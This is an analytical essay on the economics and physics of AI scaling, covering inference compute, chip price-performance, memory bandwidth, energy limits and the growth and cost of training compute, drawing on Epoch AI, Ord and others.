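Most of what RL gained came through longer answers. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argued that the growth of pretraining had stalled and that reasoning models owed most of their improvement to the extra compute they use on each question. In his comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the reasoning version did slightly better than the older one at equal length, and far better with chains of thought about 30 times as long. (OpenAI's later figures suggest that its own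 stall in pretraining was temporary.)

A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. If a higher level of performance takes 30 times as many tokens, it costs 30 times as much for every user. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* mentions that developers can get lasting value from this spending by using the long answers as training data for the next model.

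Epoch AI also replies that the price of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, by its estimate very roughly five- to tenfold a year, thanks to better methods and cheaper chips. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, a score of about 27 percent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the true decline could be slower.

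Both can be right because they measure different things. The price of last year's performance falls quickly, but a company that wants to surpass today's best model still faces Ord's curve, in which each further gain multiplies the number of tokens needed.

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once, as a "swarm" of agents. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports Ord's analysis, which found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Ord compares this to economists' finding that researchers in larger groups "step on each other's toes".

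The loss compounds, so if the ratio held all the way up, a million agents would be worth only as much as giving one agent about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Naam (2026), whose argument from chemistry Gwern disputed, is sceptical that swarms will bring dramatic gains. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he applies his doubts about fast self-improvement to large numbers of agents working in parallel.

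Swarms may compare better with single agents on very long tasks. A model can hold a limited number of tokens at a time (about a million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), and beyond that it has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning. Ord notes that the measurements for single agents stop short of this limit. He guesses that a single agent would gain less from extra tokens past the limit, which would make a team more competitive. Ord had hoped that agents would cooperate worse than they do, because he thinks that would have made a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely.

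### Index points and hours of work

All these gains are measured on scales that somebody chose. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute grew fivefold each year over the same period.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a different scale. It finds out how long software tasks take skilled people, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The comparison below runs the three rates side by side, starting from a model that can do one-hour tasks. It is only an illustration, because the rates come from different periods.

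| Years from the start | Training compute | Capability index | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | starting score | 1 hour |
| 1 | 5 | +14 | 3.3 hours |
| 2 | 25 | +28 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 125 | +42 | 35 hours |

The last two columns give very different impressions of how steeply compute requirements rise, but they could describe exactly the same models if task length doubles with every 8 points on the index. Each 14-point gain on the index takes five times as much compute as the previous one. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete takes only about 2.5 times the compute, because compute doubles every 5.2 months and task length every seven.

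The index, like the error of a language model or a chess rating, supports the view that requirements grow faster than computer speed. Task length supports Moravec and Sutton, since it grows geometrically along with compute. Changes in the slope give some support to McCarthy's view. The index rose only 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a new training method more than doubled the pace. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noted that the speedup came at different times at different companies. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If growing compute were the only cause, one would expect a smoother rise.

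The length of task an AI agent can complete also depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all 70-minute tasks would complete 99 percent of tasks only if they took one minute. Gus Hamilton later found that the chance of failing falls as a task goes on. His model and METR's differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99 percent of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

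Ord suspects that the cost of running the best agents has grown even faster than the length of the tasks they can do, though he found only weak evidence for this in METR's data. If he is right, part of the growth in task length comes from spending more on each attempt.

Revenue is another possible measure of performance, since it reflects what people will pay for the results. In the discussion of Ord's essays, Ben West cited OpenAI's claim that its compute and revenue had both tripled every year. If more compute caused the extra revenue, requirements would rise only in proportion to value. Ord thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI buy more compute, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

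We can't tell from the index or task length how much compute contributed, because methods and spending changed at the same time. Both measures also cover only abilities that people test. Ord notes that RL works best where a program can check the answer, and that companies train hardest on the skills they care about, so a model may improve much less on everything else.

In February 2026, Ord expected little or no slowing that year, because reinforcement learning still had room to grow by a factor of 10 to 100. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027. In November the index was still rising by 14 points a year, which is consistent with both his forecast and what his critics would expect.

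## How fast the machines improve

If each step of improvement takes several times as much compute as the last, the pace of AI depends partly on how quickly chips improve. For decades, chips improved mainly because transistors, the switches that make them up, got smaller. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law.

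Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, has held well. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. But the H100 has nearly 70 times the area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about 19 times, or once every 2.7 years.

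### Why processors stopped speeding up

More transistors don't automatically make a processor faster. The speed came from a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × f. C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip takes per second. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of the transistor by a factor k and lowers the voltage by the same factor, C and V both fall by k, and the smaller transistor can switch k times as often. Its power changes by

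(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The transistor's area also shrinks by k², so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With k at about 1.4, each new generation had twice as many transistors in the same area and ran 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage. At very low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely, and the current that leaks through it wastes power. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks and speeds up, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. Chip designers therefore mostly stopped raising the frequency. Intel sold a processor that ran at 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion steps per second) in 2004 and cancelled a 4 GHz version. Twenty years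 later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 GHz.

Programs whose steps must run one after another have sped up fairly little since then. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, as Moore's law predicted, and designers used them to do more calculations at once.

### Parallel chips and shorter numbers

Neural networks suit parallel chips because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry of the result separately. An H100 runs at less than 2 GHz, about half the frequency of Intel's 2004 processor. It reaches 10^15 FLOP/s by doing about half a million operations in every clock cycle. Liang describes the same change, from general-purpose processors that improved with Moore's law to specialised chips built for this kind of multiplication.

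In an essay on diminishing returns written soon after GPT-4's release, the forum writer Brian complained that people overemphasise Moore's law when discussing AI hardware. He argued that most of the improvement had come from reorganising chips for parallel work and writing efficient low-level instructions for them. He compared the older way of running neural networks to using a power plant's electricity to shine a giant flashlight at solar panels. Engineers can remove that inefficiency only once. He expected these gains to stall within ten years and put the chance of AGI by 2043 at less than 5 percent.

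Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, supported the first part of this argument with numbers in a 2023 talk. He estimated that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at running neural networks had grown a thousandfold in ten years, and he divided the gain into four factors:

16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16 to the speedup. Instructions that each perform a whole block of multiplications contributed a factor of 12.5, and skipping some multiplications by zero contributed a factor of 2. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5.

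Shorter numbers help so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four. From 4 bits, the length can be halved at most twice more, and models may not work well after either halving. Dally's figures therefore also support Dettmers's view that the one-off improvements are running out.

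### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI's price-performance study measures how quickly the computing performance that buyers get per dollar has grown. It covers 24 kinds of chip sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, which corresponds to doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years.

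Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. The following figures come from the study's sales data.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
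| Spring 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

A given chip gets only slightly cheaper after its release. The H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The average therefore moves mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. Because the three years of data contain only one large switch, the growth estimate depends on how it is calculated. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year instead of 49.

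A longer comparison gives more confidence in the trend. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold in the roughly nine years between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and the GB300, which is also about 49 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about seven times as much computing after five years. Moravec's rule in 1976 was a tenfold gain in five years, so improvement in price-performance has slowed surprisingly little since the end of Dennard scaling.

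Price-performance has still improved far too slowly to meet demand alone. The training compute of leading language models grew fivefold a year, and these gains provided a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.4 had to come mostly from buying more chips.

Dettmers could object that the Blackwell jump came from another short number format. The study partly allows for this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. But Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 list about three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8. If Epoch AI used the 4-bit figure, the chip scores 1.5 times as high as it would at 8 bits. That would explain a good part, but not all, of the GB300's advantage over the H100.

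The prices cover only the chip on its card or module, not the rest of the server. For Google and Amazon, which designed chips mainly for their own data centers, the study uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but this compares Google's cost with a selling price that includes Nvidia's high profit margin. By reducing that margin, competition could give most buyers more performance per dollar even if the chips did not improve.

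### Waiting for memory

The study's peak speeds also leave out the time a chip spends waiting for data. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read all the weights the model is using from memory for each token. For example, a model with 35 billion 16-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. A single H100 running this model can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second and has to do two operations per weight for each token.

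Reading: 70 / 3,350 = 0.021 seconds

Arithmetic: 2 × 35 billion / 10^15 = 0.00007 seconds

Reading the model's weights from memory takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. The chip generates at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would be hardly any faster.

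Computing speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Over two decades, peak computing speed rose about 60,000-fold and bandwidth 100-fold, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing. At those rates, computing speed doubled about every 15 months and bandwidth about every three years. The figures for recent chips probably overstate the imbalance a little, since some of the gain in computing speed came from using shorter numbers, which also leave fewer bytes to read.

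Operators can reduce the waiting by serving many users together, because the chip then reads the weights once for everybody. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to its GB300 system. Two very different results could each be accurately reported as the system's speed. With five requests at a time, it wrote about 800 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it wrote almost 49,000 tokens a second, about 61 times as many, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

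Users can share the weights, but each session usually needs its own cache, which holds intermediate results for the session's text. An AI agent that works on a task for hours builds up a lot of text and needs a large cache. In the example above, the weights take up 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving 10 for caches. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so the same weights leave 218. It therefore has room for about 22 times as many sessions of the same length, with only 3.6 times as much memory.

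Connections between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them across several, which must exchange results for every token. Fast links let more chips work together and share each copy of the weights, which leaves more memory for caches.

### Machines for AI agents

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the agent workloads in the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Linking the chips in groups of 72 instead of eight gives about 1.9 times the capacity per chip, with practically the same silicon.

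In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second shows that, for each unit of arithmetic speed, the machines became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, a gain that counting only FLOP would miss.

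The capacities come from a model of how chips handle agents' work, so they depend on its assumptions. A direct test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also showed an improvement. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 ran agents 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

Nvidia claims even larger gains for Vera Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent work, and tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost. These are the manufacturer's own measurements, and "up to" may refer to a setting that especially favours the new system. Output varies greatly with the number of users and the speed each one gets, so a seller can easily choose a flattering comparison.

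Some of the gain doesn't require new chips. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which one server handled 512 coding sessions at a time. When the server kept old caches on fast storage drives instead of discarding them, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens with the same chips. Without the drives, 60 percent of the server's work in reading text repeated earlier calculations. WEKA has an interest in this result, but the amount of repeated work shows how far a server's useful output can fall below what its chips could produce.

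These gains apply much less to pretraining. There the chip processes large batches of text whose tokens are all known in advance, so it can do a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the weights. For pretraining, the 2.5-fold increase in operations per second is a better guide to how much the GB300 improves on the H100. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since the model has to write long answers before it can learn from them. If reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, as Ord expects, faster memory and links will matter more for training.

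### Energy and atoms

An H100 uses about 700 watts to do 10^15 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least

k × T × ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The H100 uses more than 200 million times as much per operation, but an operation on 16-bit numbers switches a great many transistors, and signals also have to travel along wires. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI took these losses into account in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They estimated that the current type of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as the chips of that time. That is between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, chips would reach the limit in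 the late 2030s.

A limit on energy efficiency doesn't immediately limit price-performance. Running an H100 for five years takes about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost roughly $2,500 at 8 cents each. The chip costs about ten times as much. Manufacturers could therefore make computing several times cheaper even if the energy per operation never fell again. Eventually electricity would become the main cost, and cheaper chips would no longer help much.

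Transistors also can't shrink much further. The gate, which turns the current on and off, is about 15 nanometres long in advanced chips. (Names such as "3-nanometre process" don't describe the size of any part.) At about 5 nanometres, a growing share of electrons tunnel through the transistor even when it is off. As a rough estimate, cutting a transistor's length and width to a third would fit nine times as many into the same area, or about three more doublings. Manufacturers can also stack transistors on top of one another, but this adds transistors without making each one more efficient, so the chip becomes harder to cool.

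### The research behind each doubling

Sustaining Moore's law has also taken more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, treats the growth rate of transistor counts as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity. Transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but the research effort behind that growth increased 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. Each researcher's productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years.

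The economists estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Some of that spending went to work that didn't add transistors, such as making chips easier to program, so the true fall in productivity may have been smaller than they estimated. It is also unclear how much transistor counts matter for AI, since Dally credits smaller transistors with only a small part of the gain.

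Steady progress again takes geometrically growing effort, the pattern Lighthill and Dettmers described, but here the effort grows by only about 7 percent a year. An industry can keep paying for that if its income grows faster, and Nvidia more than tripled its annual research spending between its 2021 and 2025 financial years. The difficulty would become serious if sales stopped growing or companies could no longer find enough engineers.

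### AI in chip design

AI might reduce the number of engineers needed to design chips. In 2021, researchers at Google published a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip. Google has used it for several generations of its own chips. Other researchers disputed Google's comparison with older methods, and some found that well-tuned conventional software did as well or better.

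Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying grids of numbers, and Google included the simpler circuit in an upcoming chip. AlphaEvolve also sped up a low-level program by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These savings are small compared with the 49 percent a year in Epoch AI's study.

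In 2026 the startup Verkor reported a much more ambitious result with its agent Design Conductor. From a 219-word description, the agent produced the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, with a calculated frequency of about 1.5 GHz. The processor was far simpler than an AI chip, and the agent used design rules made for research that no factory uses. The result is better evidence that AI can take over routine design work than that it can improve on the best human designs.

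By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, AI would only have to double the output of chip researchers every ten years to make up for the decline in their productivity. That seems achievable for the parts of the work done on a computer. Manufacturing development is harder to speed up because engineers have to process real silicon and wait weeks or months for the results.

Cheaper design would also make it worthwhile to develop more specialized chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that chips already differ so much in their number formats and memory that a FLOP on one isn't comparable to a FLOP on another. It also argues that future improvements are increasingly unlikely to follow historical trends. If so, forecasters will learn more from measuring how much useful work each new machine does on the programs people want to run than from extending the 49 percent trend.

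## How more machines have filled the gap

In 2012 a researcher in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, on two video-game graphics cards in five to six days. Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 was far larger.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Llama 3, 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,200-fold |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 54 | 10-fold |
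| Peak FLOP/s of each chip | 1.6 × 10^12 | 10^15 | 630-fold |

The AlexNet figures come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The three increases multiply to about 50 million in 12 years, or 4.4-fold a year. Better chips supplied a factor of only 630, part of which came from using shorter numbers. The remaining factor of roughly 80,000 came from using more chips for longer.

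Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models in general has grown at the same rate, 4.4-fold a year, since 2010, and attributes most of the growth to increased spending. It estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown slightly faster, at fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval, fourfold to sixfold), for a total increase of about 10,000-fold among the five largest models.

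### Where the fivefold figure comes from

Companies often don't publish their training compute, so somebody has to estimate it from what they do publish. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the methods. If a developer reveals a language model's size and the amount of text it trained on, the calculation is

training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

Each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model predicts a token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations (FLOP).

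Sometimes a developer reveals only the hardware. Epoch AI then multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they probably reached, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI reported, for example, that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by Nvidia V100 chips, which peak at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30 percent of peak speed the total is

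2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It warns against using these estimates to study how performance depends on compute, because that would be circular.

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitting a line. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, it found that the slope depends on which models are included.

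| Models included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1-fold |
| The ten largest at any time | from 2010 | 5.3-fold |
| The ten largest, without two AlphaGo programs | after 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| The ten largest, with those programs | after 2018 | 3.3-fold |
| All notable language models | from mid-2017 | 9.5-fold |
| The ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |

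Language models grew so fast at first because they started out much smaller than the largest AI models of other kinds. They caught up in about 2020. The two AlphaGo programs from 2017 used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to play games that served as training data, so including them makes later growth look slower.

Epoch AI also tested the trend on individual models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from there, the largest training run would have reached 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The trend continued through Grok 4 in July 2025, which took about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, equivalent to 4.3-fold growth a year.

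The estimate for GPT-4 is very uncertain. OpenAI didn't disclose the figure, so Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. It labels the result "speculative", meaning that it could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 31. Such errors affect the trend less because they are spread over several years. If the last model in a five-year series used only a third as much compute as estimated, growth over the series would be fourfold a year instead of fivefold, since the fifth root of 3 is about 1.25.

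Information about training runs has become scarcer since early 2025. In September 2026, the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was still Grok 4's, a model then 14 months old. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, somebody would have completed a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November. Colossus 2 had enough hardware for this, since its 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed. But a developer may use such a site for many smaller jobs, or for serving customers.

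At least one prominent model, GPT-5, broke the pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the usual hundredfold increase from one GPT model to the next would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pretrain it in 2025, but OpenAI didn't scale it up in this way. The evidence for fivefold growth is therefore good up to early 2025, but the rate since then is partly an extrapolation.

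### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into three components, by fitting a separate trend to each.

| Component | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured for training compute over the same period, because many models lack data on at least one component. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth. (Shares of growth are calculated from logarithms because the components multiply.) Developers may also have got better at keeping their chips busy, which would add about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models had figures for this.

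Adding chips has depended on better programming as well as money. According to Amodei and Hernandez, most large results from 2012 to 2014 came from training on one to eight GPUs, because few researchers had the software and equipment to use more. From 2014 to 2016, large results came from training on 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods then made larger numbers of GPUs useful, for instance by letting a model process much larger batches of data at each step. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs that Google used in 2016 for an experimental system called NASv3 with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3. Google trained Gemini Ultra on even more chips but didn't publish the number.

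Longer training runs let a developer do more calculation without buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a one-month run would grow to more than five months in five years. This can't continue for much longer, because a developer who spends too long on one run misses out on better chips and methods that appear in the meantime.

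So far, training compute has outgrown the supply of chips mainly because training runs have lasted longer. More chips and faster chips together raised the computing power behind the largest runs about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The world's stock of Nvidia's AI chips grew almost as fast, at 2.3-fold a year.

### What it has cost

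Training compute grows fivefold a year, but price-performance improves only about 1.5-fold, so the cost of the largest runs has to rise about 3.4-fold a year (5 / 1.49). Epoch AI's own estimate of the growth in training costs is 3.5-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, since the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023 and the training trend starts in 2020. Multiplying the components of cost gives slightly slower growth, 3.1-fold a year. More chips and longer runs multiply the chip-hours in a run by about 2.6 each year (1.69 × 1.53), and the price of Nvidia's leading chip has risen 1.2-fold a year (5.5-fold in about nine years).

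Even a gap of 3.4 a year becomes very large if it continues.

| After five years | Factor |
|---|---|
| Operations in the largest run | 5^5 = 3,125 |
| Operations that a dollar buys | 1.49^5 ≈ 7.3 |
| Left for spending or longer runs | 3,125 / 7.3 ≈ 425 |

Running the same machines for longer can cover part of the factor of 425. If training time grows 1.4-fold a year, it contributes a factor of about 5.4, so the machines need to be worth only about 80 times as much. But a company that rents its chips pays for the extra hours, and one that owns them can't use them for anything else during that time.

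The argument that progress must slow holds only if nothing else fills the gap between demand and better machines. In the 2020s higher spending filled most of it, and spending started low enough to leave plenty of room for growth. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, roughly 110 times as much four years later. That is a 3.2-fold increase each year, although the 2024 figure covers more than one model.

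The final runs accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research that year. A developer's total computing bill also includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The growth of training costs is less certain than these totals may suggest. As recently as September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth of AI development budgets at only two- to threefold a year.

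### New chips and larger data centers

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth shows signs of having slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may be due to buyers being between chip generations, because Nvidia had only recently begun shipping its Rubin chips and hadn't yet recorded any sales.

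Spending and better chips contribute about equally to the rate of 2.5. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Spread over about three years, this is 1.6-fold a year. If the mix of spending stayed the same, and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing every year, capacity would grow by

1.6 × 1.49 ≈ 2.4

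a year, close to the measured rate. Google's chips show the same combination over a much shorter period. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the quarter before. The computing power of those chips doubled, because Google was also moving to more powerful models.

Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of computing power as long as they start from a small share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a measure it notes is based on chips' specifications on paper. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the total for research, training and serving customers combined. At 30 percent of peak speed, 20 million H100s could repeat the whole training run of Grok 4, the largest known, in about a day, though no developer could link them all in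 practice.

The largest data centers have also grown faster than the total supply. The dates and capacities below come from Epoch AI. The last row is the record listed on its November 2026 trends page.

| Date | Largest known AI data center | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
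| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |

The record rose 15-fold in 26 months, which agrees with the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured, or 3.3-fold growth a year. If developers used the largest site for their largest run and made that run 1.4 times longer each year, training compute would grow about 4.6-fold a year, nearly the rate Epoch AI reports. A developer can also spread a run over several data centers, so a run can exceed the capacity of the largest site.

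### Forecasts that growth would soon end

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip. They expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years because the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also had far more chips for running finished models than for training, and could switch some of them to training. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware.

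The 3.4-month doubling had already stopped. The last large result in the analysis, AlphaGo Zero of October 2017, took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 took about twice as much in May 2020. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the total by more than 500 over those 31 months. The trend had looked so steep partly because it ended with a Go program that could generate as much training data as its designers could pay for. Epoch AI suggests another possible reason, though it isn't confident in it. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. After that they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

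Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the fast trend, with its doubling time of 3.5 months. He assumed that the largest experiment cost $10 million and that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He also assumed that a technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

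The calculation is easiest in tenfold steps. Compute grew by 1.03 steps a year. Falling prices offset 0.08 to 0.25 of a step, so the cost of the largest experiment grew by 0.78 to 0.95 steps a year. The increase from $10 million to $20 billion is 3.3 steps, which takes

3.3 / 0.95 ≈ 3.5 years to 3.3 / 0.78 ≈ 4.2 years

The government could sustain the trend for about one more year. Carey's own figures are a few months longer because he confused years per step with steps per year in his formula. After allowing for much cheaper specialised chips, he concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

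Carey presented these figures as upper limits, and as upper limits they were correct. But the trend ended long before anyone came near his spending limits. Even OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost only a fortieth of what he thought a company could pay. He had shown that tenfold growth couldn't last, but not how long companies could afford fivefold growth.

By 2021, compute use had visibly fallen below the trend of doubling every 3.4 months. Lyzhov (2021) calculated in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that a model would need about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 to return to the trend, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser still wrote that the doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although by their own figures GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend required.

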